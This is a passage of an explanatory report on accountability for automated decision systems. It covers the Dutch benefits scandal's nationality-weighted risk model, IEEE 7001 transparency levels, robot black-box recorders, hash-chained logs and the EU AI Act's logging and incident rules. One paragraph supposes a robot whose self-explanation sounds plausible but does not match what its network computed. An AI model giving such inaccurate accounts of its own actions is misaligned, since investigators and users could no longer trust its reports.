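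A rough calculation also suggests that the model selected only a minority of the victims. At 100 claims a month, it would have sent officials 6,000 claims in five years, while 42,000 people had come forward as victims by June 2021. The number selected may have been higher if many claims scored above 0.8. Still, Amnesty calls the model "a small but important" aspect of the scandal.

An invented example shows how the two causes combined. Take 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 foreign families, and suppose that 5 per cent of each group have made a small mistake. Officials check 1 per cent of the Dutch families and, because of the model, 2 per cent of the foreign ones:

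Dutch: 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 families caught

Foreign: 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 families caught

If the law lets officials recover only the €100 that each family underpaid, the Dutch families lose €500 in total and the foreign families lose €1,000. If officials reclaim €14,400 from each family, the totals rise to €72,000 and €144,000. The foreign families lose twice as much as the Dutch families because of the model, and full recovery under the law multiplies both groups' losses by 144.

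The model could also have reinforced its own bias. If the office treated every unchecked claim as correct when it retrained the model, foreign families would appear to make mistakes twice as often (10 in 10,000 compared with 5 in 10,000), although the real rates were equal. Whether this happened depends on how the office chose its training examples.

### From the first warnings to the fines

The table combines dates from Amnesty, the regulator's documents and press reports.

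| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The benefits office starts using the risk model |
| 2016–2017 | Four public bodies warn that the benefits system can quickly push people into serious financial trouble |
| April and July 2017 | Informants tell the data protection authority that the benefits office may be using nationality to select people for checks |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman finds that the office treated 232 families too harshly |
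| 2018 | The scandal becomes widely known |
| October 2018 | Nationality no longer appears in the model |
| July 2020 | The data protection authority publishes its findings |
| December 2020 | The parliamentary committee reports; the government promises victims at least €30,000 each |
| January 2021 | The government resigns |
| November 2021 | The data protection authority fines the finance minister €2.75 million |
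| April 2022 | It fines the ministry another €3.7 million, over a fraud blacklist |

The regulator published its finding more than three years after the first tip. When the regulator asked about nationality in 2017, the tax authority replied that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The head of the benefits office corrected this 21 months later. "We were misled several times," the regulator's chairman said, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

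Better monitoring of the model might not have exposed the wider scandal. Random rechecks would have caught the invented benefits agency's wrong decisions within two months, but a Dutch official who rechecked a demand for €14,400 under the same strict rules would have confirmed it. Monitoring checks decisions against the rules, and here the rules were a large part of the problem. The useful warnings came from parents, the ombudsman and others who could see how the decisions affected people. One came from Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, who advised in 2017 that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her advice.

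### Missing records and the burden of proof

The benefits office did not document how it trained the model before March 2016. It told the regulator that the nationality indicator dated from 2013, but the regulator could confirm its use only from 2016. In July 2013 an official also ordered monthly searches to count benefit applications by nationality. An employee later deleted the searches, citing data protection rules, and only one result survived, in another employee's own files. The regulator could not establish how long the counts went on or what anyone did with them.

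These gaps limit what individual parents can prove. To find out whether nationality led to a particular check, someone would need the family's data, the scorecard for that month and the scores of the other claims. They could then recalculate the score as if the parents were Dutch and see whether the claim would still have been among the top 100. This may be possible for some checks after March 2016. For earlier ones it probably isn't, so a foreign parent checked in 2014 may never learn whether a Dutch parent with the same file would also have been checked.

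During the scandal, parents had to prove they were entitled to the benefit. Many asked which document was missing or which fact was wrong, and got no answer. Meanwhile, the office could accuse them of deliberate intent based only on the size of their debt.

Under European human rights case law and the GDPR, the regulator required the benefits office to justify treating people differently by nationality, and the office couldn't. This was much fairer than putting the burden on the parents, since only the office had the scorecards. But the regulator ruled on whether the office had broken the law, and its finding did not cancel any family's debt.

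### What money could repair

The state can pay back money it wrongly took, cancel debts and add compensation. It began with a flat payment of at least €30,000, so that victims didn't have to prove every loss before being paid. By June 2021, 19,000 people had received that amount or more, a total of at least €570 million. A flat sum is quick, but it overpays some people and is far too little for anyone who lost a house or a business, so the government also had to assess individual losses.

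That work is still going on. The government's half-yearly update, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), reports that officials had finished nearly all the full assessments and applications for help with debts before 2026. The remaining work is mostly compensation for further damage. To claim it, parents can either tell their story to SGH, a foundation that works out a sum from their account, or list their losses themselves on MijnHerstel, a government website.

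Both routes use the same principles, but the website can produce an offer within a month, while SGH takes three times as long. Four in five parents still choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some may not trust a government form after what happened to them, or may want someone to listen to them. In September the member of parliament Moinat asked ministers, in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), about a press report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH took up their claims.

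The government wants everyone entitled to this extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. SGH settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675. At 675 a month, it would settle roughly 10,000 claims in the fifteen months that remained in September 2026. At its present pace, that many would take nearly three years, until the middle of 2029. Palmen, the lawyer who gave the warning in 2017, is now the minister responsible for the repairs. She has created a task force to speed them up, and the government has sent parliament a bill that clarifies the steps and deadlines (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

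Money can't undo some of the other harm, such as the evictions, illness and divorces Amnesty describes. Some victims' children went into care, and a government letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026) sets out the support now available to them. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes a couple whose two daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family. It also reports that, for now, officials will not reassess the files of all the children taken into care, although parents had been promised this. Debt may not have been the reason in every case, since families can have several problems at once, but without a review parents may never find out whether it was the reason in theirs.

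Amnesty also objected in 2021 that the compensation scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination. A Dutch and a foreign parent with equal losses would receive the same amount, even if only the foreign parent had come under suspicion because of nationality.

### What the tax authority changed

*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, the November 2021 decision by the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the ministry €2.75 million. That equals fewer than a hundred minimum payments to victims. A fine on a ministry also costs the state little, because the state pays it to itself. Its main use is to establish publicly that the ministry broke the law.

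The 2022 fine, described in DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022), concerned a separate list of suspected fraudsters. Such a list can do harm without any machine learning. This one held data on about a quarter of a million people. According to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*, an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on the list, and nobody could get off it.

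In 2025 the government accepted that another risk analysis system, RAM, had broken privacy and security rules, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025). That October, Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) drew attention to a press report that more than fifty of the tax authority's current algorithms were illegal. The tax authority called this exaggerated, saying the regulator had only questioned whether the algorithms complied with the GDPR. Even on that account, more than four years after the scandal brought down a government, the tax authority still could not show its regulator that these algorithms were lawful.

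### SyRI, Smart Check and the South African grant

A Dutch court had stopped one secret system before the regulator reported on the benefits office. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside could check how the system worked. The judges could not verify the government's description of the type of model used. The claimants didn't have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. This matters because people may never discover that a system has scored them, and a right to an explanation is little help if they don't know to ask for one.

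Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on it in 2025. The city chose a readable type of model, left out nationality and gender, consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, and tested for bias. An early version wrongly flagged too many people with a migrant background, so the developers adjusted the weight of the training examples. In a 2023 pilot with real applications, the model was instead biased against Dutch citizens and women, it did no better than caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

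Smart Check's designers could not predict how it would treat real applicants, even with a readable model and careful tests. But Amsterdam limited the pilot, measured its results by group and was prepared to stop it. The benefits office also had a readable model, and used it for years without such a trial. A pilot like Amsterdam's can still harm people, but it limits how many are harmed before officials find out.

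Automated decisions can go badly wrong even without an opaque model, as happened in South Africa. The country's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with almost no income. Software decides who qualifies by checking bank accounts and government databases. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that the software could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for a relative. The software may have followed this rule perfectly, but the rule was a bad measure of poverty. Gaffley says that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and blames the updated digital process.

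The High Court in Pretoria ruled in January 2025 that several of the SRD grant's regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. It ordered the government to allow applications in person, raise the income limit and gradually increase the grant. The government appealed. The campaigners who brought the case told the appeal judges that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 per cent of the time, while officials rejected 99 per cent of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Rejecting most appeals would be reasonable if most of the original refusals were right, but if about a third were wrong, a working appeal system should overturn far more than one in a hundred, unless the people who appeal have unusually weak cases. Appeals that rely on the same faulty data will mostly repeat the original errors.

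The appeal process was online too. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, one judge asked whether people who can't afford a mobile phone should have to apply online, and the Treasury warned that the High Court's order could cost up to 139 billion rand a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). Three months later, the court had still not ruled, and the government had put its plans for a permanent income grant on hold until it did (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

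## IEEE 7001 and recorders for robots

The Dutch benefits office could not show how it had trained its risk model before March 2016 because it hadn't documented the work. A standard can require such records in advance, but it is effective only if an assessor can tell whether a system meets it. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is meant to be exact enough for an assessor to do this. It covers software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems as well as robots.

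### Five groups, each with its own scale

Guidelines on AI ethics mention transparency more often than any other principle, but they define it differently and often vaguely. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how an IEEE working group made transparency testable. The group defined it as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, be relevant to the causes of what the system did, and come in a form the stakeholder can understand.

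Different people need different information, so the standard has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The table gives two of the scales from the 2021 draft, shortened and applied to robots. An actuator is a motor or other part that moves the robot.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
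|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of a plain manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
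| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | The log also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

An assessor only has to decide whether the feature required at a given level can be shown to be present. Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but the levels for users are independent, so a designer may offer a simulation without a manual. Level 1 describes what a well-designed system already had in 2021, and the working group deliberately set some higher levels beyond what engineers could build at the time.

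A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a decent manual and no log would qualify. Winfield and colleagues say it is misleading to report only that a system "complies", and want its makers to give the result for every group. The levels a system should reach depend on how much harm it could do. Designers are supposed to work that out in an ethical risk assessment, and the British standard BS 8611 gives a method for doing one.

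### A robot teddy bear

An assessor can use the standard to rate an existing system. The main example is RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that crawls, recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, and talks to a child using an online chatbot. An earlier risk assessment had identified three problems: a child might come to believe the bear cares for them, hackers might get into it, and it kept no log. The ratings assume that the maker has since added a log.

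| Group | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | The parents' manual explains risks such as addiction and over-trust; an online visual guide serves parents and children |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts or wakes up |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | The bear has a certificate under the European standard for electric toys, and certifiers can see how the maker validated it |
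| Accident investigators | 2 | The bear logs sensor inputs, commands and actuator outputs |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | They can obtain the ethical risk assessment |

Without the new log, the bear would presumably have scored 0 for accident investigators. Its level 1 for the public also offers limited protection, because a friend who arrives after the bear has announced itself gets no warning that its eyes are cameras. Level 2 would require information about the data it collects.

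A company can also use the standard to specify a system it hasn't built yet. In the other example, a fictional firm called nextVac plans a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. It chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, 3 for certifiers and investigators, and 4 for lawyers, who could follow complete audit trails of the firm's quality and ethics procedures. The firm also has to justify not choosing higher levels. It sees no need to log the reasons for the robot's decisions, because the robot will have few behaviours and won't learn. By the same reasoning, level 4 is easier to justify for the talking bear than for the vacuum cleaner, but the bear reaches only level 2.

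### A flight recorder for robots

The investigators' scale builds on Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), which proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called the recorder "ethical" because they thought it irresponsible to do without one. Winfield later argued, in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, that the law should require such recorders.

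*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of a technical standard for recorders in social robots, which are designed to interact with people. The recorder keeps one record that identifies the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it, another that indexes the stored data, and a long series of records about what the robot did. The records in this series can hold motor commands and actual positions, battery level, sensor readings, sound clips, camera pictures, the user's commands, the robot's replies, and a code for each decision with an optional reason. But the draft makes all of these fields optional, presumably because robots differ so much. A recorder that stored little more than the time and a checksum would arguably conform.

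By default, the recorder stores motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds, a camera picture every ten, and commands and replies as they occur. A box that falls two metres lands after √(2 × 2 / 9.8) ≈ 0.64 seconds, so the whole fall could happen between two sensor readings. Flight recorders, by comparison, take key readings several times a second.

The draft sets no minimum storage time. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The example picture in the draft takes up 307,200 bytes, so saving one every ten seconds would use about 2.65 gigabytes a day, and a 32-gigabyte card would hold at most twelve days. That is longer than the 17 to 25 hours typical of aircraft recorders, or the 30 seconds or less of some car recorders. However, the draft does not require the recorder to stop overwriting after an accident, so someone has to secure the data before it is overwritten.

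There are no privacy rules either, although the recorder may photograph the inside of an old person's home thousands of times a day. Overwriting limits how long the pictures last, but not who can look at them before then. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) proposes that robots log only what their current tasks require, that people give explicit consent before anyone reuses the data for training or other purposes, and that operators state how long they keep recordings and how they protect them. It also recommends a visible signal whenever a robot is recording. Such limits could remove evidence that an investigator later needs, so a designer has to decide in advance which accidents investigators should be able to explain from the log.

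### Staged accidents

The RoboTIPS project, run by researchers in Bristol and Oxford, tested the recorder by staging accidents and asking investigators to explain them. In its first scenario, an old woman named Rose falls and her care robot fails to call for help. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, worked through this scenario on paper using why-because analysis. Investigators list the relevant facts, including things that should have happened but didn't. They then link causes to effects by taking pairs of events and asking whether the later one would have occurred without the earlier one.

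In the paper version, Rose slips off a chair while reaching for a high cupboard, so the robot did not cause her fall. It fails to raise the alarm because a cleaner's disinfectant has damaged its sensors, its wireless connection keeps dropping, and Rose, who has forgotten her alarm bracelet, is too far away for it to hear her. The log shows that the robot had repeatedly asked aloud for help with its connection. Rose probably didn't understand the problem, and the robot had no way to tell an engineer.

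Volunteers acted out a version of this scenario in April 2022 with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Winfield reported in *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation* (2022) that two investigators who didn't know the plot correctly worked out the robot's part in it. According to RoboTIPS (2025), two investigators succeeded again with the full event that July. In a mock investigation in June 2023, other investigators traced the strange behaviour of a girl's robot dog to a software virus. The team didn't stage the incident itself because it didn't want to act out psychological harm to a child.

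*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. A warehouse worker, "Paul", wears a powered exoskeleton to lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and carries on alone. A box drops on his face, and he says the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands. The recorder stored twelve values a second, including elbow positions and readings from sensors on his arm muscles.

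The two investigators examined the equipment, interviewed the witnesses and then read the log. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed his supervisor. But an unplanned fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle readings, so they had little confidence in this finding. They were much surer about the second accident, because every value had dropped to zero when the box fell. The exoskeleton had lost power, as the organisers had planned. Among other changes, the investigators recommended a fail-safe to keep it from freezing under load.

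Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but they also report that a broken recorder could have produced them. They therefore propose a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators also lacked an exoskeleton specialist and found the log hard to read. They asked for a tool to plot or replay the data, which IEEE 7001 requires at level 5. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions, though they warned that a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete.

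These trials are good evidence that a recorder is useful, but they can't show how much it adds, because no second team investigated the same accident without one. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had also helped write the project's investigation method. In the July 2022 trial, Pepper followed a predefined script, so that investigation didn't test whether investigators can use a log to explain a learned component's mistake.

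Real investigations would also need a body with the expertise to carry them out. In 2020 Winfield and colleagues noted that Britain had air accident investigators but no equivalent for social robots, and doubted that its care or workplace safety regulators had the expertise.

### Making a record tamper-evident

Investigators also need to know that nobody has changed the log. Under the draft standard, each record ends with a checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents, which reveals accidental damage. It offers little protection against deliberate changes, because anyone who alters a record can calculate a matching checksum.

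A chain of hashes does better. A cryptographic hash function H turns any data into a number of fixed length, in such a way that finding two inputs with the same output is practically impossible. Each entry's hash depends on the entry xᵢ and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

To illustrate the effect with a toy function, let H(h, x) be the remainder when (h + x)² is divided by 997, and start from h₀ = 0. A hospital robot with a speed limit of 30 centimetres a second logs three speeds and then hits a visitor. The robot's maker later changes the second speed in the log from 45 to 25.

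| Entry | Original speed | Original hash | Altered speed | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 144 | 12 | 144 |
| 2 | 45 | 826 | 25 | 645 |
| 3 | 30 | 938 | 30 | 993 |

If the hospital received the last hash, 938, before the change, it can tell that the log was altered. The toy function is far too weak for real use, because the maker could also change the third speed to 211 and the final hash would be 938 again. For SHA-256, a widely used function with 256-bit outputs, there is no publicly known practical way to find such a substitute.

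The scheme depends on the hospital's copy of the hashes, because a maker that held the only copy could rewrite the log and recalculate the whole chain. Even with the hospital's copy, the maker could drop any entries made since it last sent a hash, so it should send them often. The recorder can overwrite old records as long as it keeps the hash that came just before the oldest surviving entry. The chain can't correct false readings, so it would have preserved the errors from the sensors that disinfectant had damaged on Rose's robot.

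### Proving that everyone got the same rule

Hashes can also hold a company to a rule that it wants to keep secret. A plain hash may give the secret away. If a lender published the hash of its cut-off, a competitor could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by adding a long random number r to the message m:

c = H(r, m)

The lender publishes c and keeps r and m secret. Nobody can work out m from c, and the lender can't later produce a different m that matches c. If a court orders the lender to reveal r and m, anyone can check them against c.

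*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposed that organisations commit to their decision rules in this way before using them, then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, Ann can convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again, and Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would guess correctly twenty times in a row only once in about a million attempts. Twenty correct answers therefore convince Ben that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

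A lender's proof would establish this statement about an applicant with data x who received decision y:

The lender knows a rule f and a number r such that H(r, f) = c and f(x) = y.

The applicant can check the proof using only c, x and y. If every applicant's proof refers to the same c, the lender must have applied the same rule to all of them, and must have chosen it before it saw their applications. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. The rule f could be a neural network, because the proof shows only that the lender carried out the calculation correctly. For large networks, though, producing the proof takes far more computing than making the decision.

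CK, the Austrian phone customer, was shown a favourable score by a credit agency that didn't match the assessment behind her refusal. A commitment would have let her demand proof that the refusal and the score came from the same rule. It would not have helped with the nationality indicator in the Dutch risk model, because the benefits office applied those points to every foreign applicant and could have proved that it did so consistently. The proof also doesn't check the data x, so it would not reveal a debt wrongly entered in someone's file.

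People therefore still have to judge whether the rule is good. A commitment makes that easier, because a court or regulator that later inspects the rule can be sure it is the one the organisation committed to.

### Uptake by 2026

The IEEE published the final version of IEEE 7001, the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, in March 2022 (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) included it in a review of standards for such systems. They warned that most existing standards assume engineers can set a system's requirements before it goes into operation, an assumption that doesn't suit systems that keep learning.

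In 2021, Winfield and colleagues named two signs of success for the standard, its use in real systems and the creation of specialised versions for fields such as healthcare and vehicles. There is little public evidence of either. The recorder has also attracted more interest than use. The Responsible Technology Institute's *the open standard on the ethical black box for robots* describes a presentation of the draft to a British parliamentary group, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) still cites the 2017 proposal. Tribonix, the company behind the exoskeleton, let the researchers fit a recorder for their trial, which is a much smaller commitment than selling robots with recorders.

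Manufacturers may see little to gain, because a low rating could put off customers and a good log could be used as evidence against the company that kept it. Companies that sell in Europe may pay more attention to a European standard on logging, still in draft in 2026, because it is tied to legal duties.

### A high score with an unexplained component

A system can score well under IEEE 7001 even if nobody understands its learned component. RoboTED scores 2 on the scales for four of the five groups, although its assessment doesn't explain how the chatbot generates its replies. Most of the levels concern manuals, certificates, logs and company procedures, which a maker can supply for any system.

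Even the reasons for decisions that level 4 requires for investigators may not explain the output of a learned component. In an example from the draft recorder standard, a robot turns left and logs the reason "obstacle detected". If a neural network had mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, the log entry would look the same. A camera image from that moment could show the investigator that the path was clear and perception had failed, but not why the network made the mistake.

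A log may be enough to prevent the next accident. In Tempe, investigators found that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, and engineers could correct that without knowing why the classifications kept changing. A log helps less when the fault lies inside the neural network. Engineers can retrain the network on similar scenes, but they can't be sure they have removed the cause.

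A robot's "why did you just do that?" function could give a plausible answer that has little to do with what its network calculated. The standard requires information to be honest, but an assessor who can't follow the network has no easy way to detect a false explanation. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues say that investigators should not take a robot's own account at face value and should weigh it with other evidence. Users have no investigator to do this for them, and Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

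They concede that some of the higher levels depend on techniques that aren't ready, especially for systems that learn, but they think an assessment is still worthwhile because it exposes such gaps. A single number for each group can hide those gaps, so assessors could rate each learned component separately. A parent would then find out that investigators could recover what RoboTED's chatbot had said to a child, but probably not why.

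## The EU AI Act's rules on logs and monitoring

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, but from December 2027 many companies that sell or use AI in the European Union will be legally required to keep logs. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for the makers of "high-risk" systems both before and after sale. Much of the work required before sale prepares for the checks that come after. For example, a company must have a plan for monitoring its system before it can sell it.

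Hiring software is a standard example of a high-risk system, and Smuha uses it as one in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. Suppose a firm in Dublin trains a neural network on old job applications and sells it to employers. One customer, a supermarket chain, gets 400 applications for each management post. The network scores them from 0 to 100, and the chain's recruiters read the 40 highest-scoring applications. Marta, an applicant who took four years off to raise her children, scores 41, and the chain rejects her without anyone reading her application.

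Under the Act, the Dublin firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Article 6, reprinted in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, exempts some software that performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover software that profiles people, as this network does.

### Duties before sale

Articles 9 to 15, available in their current wording in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, begin with risk management, which requires the firm to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One foreseeable risk is that the network gives people lower scores for career breaks, which women take more often than men. The firm must also test the network against measures and probabilistic thresholds that it set beforehand. For example, it might require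 that a woman's chance of reaching the top tenth be at least 90 per cent of a man's. This would be a statistical guarantee, but the Act lets the firm choose the number.

The technical documentation describes the network's general logic, the main design choices, the training data, the test results and the monitoring plan. The firm must keep this documentation for ten years. It can meet these requirements even if no one can follow the network's calculations.

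Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help people recognise when a system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring software, so Article 12 doesn't settle whether the log must include Marta's application or even her score.

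The firm must provide the chain with instructions that cover the network's accuracy, its known risks, and how to collect and interpret the logs. For example, if the firm tested the network only on applicants for office jobs, the chain needs to know that before using the network to choose shop managers. The instructions must also describe any features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a firm whose network has no such features may have little to add.

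The firm must also design the system for human oversight, so that people can understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, and overrule or stop it. The chain must assign that oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But its recruiters can correct only the scores they see, for example by rejecting someone the network ranked third. They will never see Marta's score, so they won't notice that the network was wrong to rank her 212th.

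The chain could fix this by adding ten randomly chosen applications from the other 360 to each recruiter's pile. After 50 vacancies, recruiters would have read 500 of these extra applications. If they judged 25 of those applicants (5 per cent) worth interviewing, the network is probably passing over about 18 suitable people per vacancy (0.05 × 360). The Act doesn't specifically require such a sample, but taking one would be a good way to meet several of its duties.

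### Monitoring once employers use the system

The rules reprinted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* require both companies to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change that period. Six months is short compared with the Dutch benefits office case, where more than three years passed between the first tip and the regulator's findings. If Marta learns from a former recruiter after eight months that the software seemed to penalise mothers, the record of her score may no longer exist.

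Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on the network's performance for as long as it is in use. The chain must also monitor the network. If the chain has reason to think the network presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the firm and the authorities.

An employer may have too little data to notice a problem by itself. Suppose that a small hotel uses the same network to choose four people to interview from 20 men and 20 women, and it picks three men and one woman. Even with no bias at all, the probability of a split at least this uneven is:

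1 − C(20,2)² / C(40,4) = 1 − 36,100 / 91,390 ≈ 0.60

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The hotel has learned almost nothing. Suppose the firm combines five of the supermarket's vacancies, with 1,000 applicants of each sex, and finds 125 men and 75 women in the top 40s. A gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 times. Something other than bias, such as a difference in experience, could still explain it, but the firm would have good reason to investigate.

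The firm therefore needs figures from its customers. The Act requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant" but doesn't specify which figures to send, so that will depend largely on their contracts. Ethnicity and health are harder to monitor than sex because EU law gives data about them special protection. A new Article 4a lets companies use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but doesn't allow other parties access to the data. Employers could probably avoid this problem by counting the results for each group themselves and sending the firm only the totals.

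### Reporting serious incidents

*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets short deadlines for reporting some harms to the authorities. They run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
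| Other serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are maximum time limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

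If the Dublin firm discovers on 1 March that its network has been discriminating unlawfully against women, it must report this by 16 March. If the discrimination has harmed people in enough countries to count as a widespread infringement, the deadline is 3 March. The firm must tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the network and could obscure the cause. It can report the problem, save a copy of the weights and then repair the network, which protects the evidence without exposing more applicants to the fault.

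The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. That should work reasonably well for a death or a power cut, but with a hiring system the firm must first notice a pattern and then decide whether it is unlawful. EU equality law can allow a rule that disadvantages women if the rule has a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary to achieve it. A firm that persuades itself that career breaks predict poor performance may therefore conclude that it has nothing to report.

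### What a rejected applicant can ask

The chain must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help choose among them. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the deployer must clearly explain what part the system played and the "main elements of the decision taken".

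The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Since nobody read Marta's application, the network in effect rejected her, and she can probably rely on the GDPR and the court ruling in the Austrian phone contract case. Article 86 is more useful to an applicant who came 30th and was rejected by a recruiter who had read the application and the score. A person made that decision, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply.

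It isn't clear how much that applicant would learn. The recruiter can describe the chain's reasons, but may know nothing about the score except the number. Austria's social ministry commissioned a guide to answering such requests, the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025). Applicants can also complain to the authorities, but the Act gives them no right to compensation, so Marta would have to claim it under other laws.

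### The new timetable

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July.

| | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
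| Commission's template for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026, binding | 2 September 2027, voluntary |

The postponement covers the rules that define high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. It doesn't cover the articles on monitoring after sale, incident reports and explanations, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But these articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules defining such systems don't apply yet, so Marta and the authorities probably can't enforce the articles against the Dublin firm before December 2027.

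The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Governments were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 countries had an official contact point on the EU's list, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). The law firm Cooley adds that, until the standards were finished, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without a settled benchmark.

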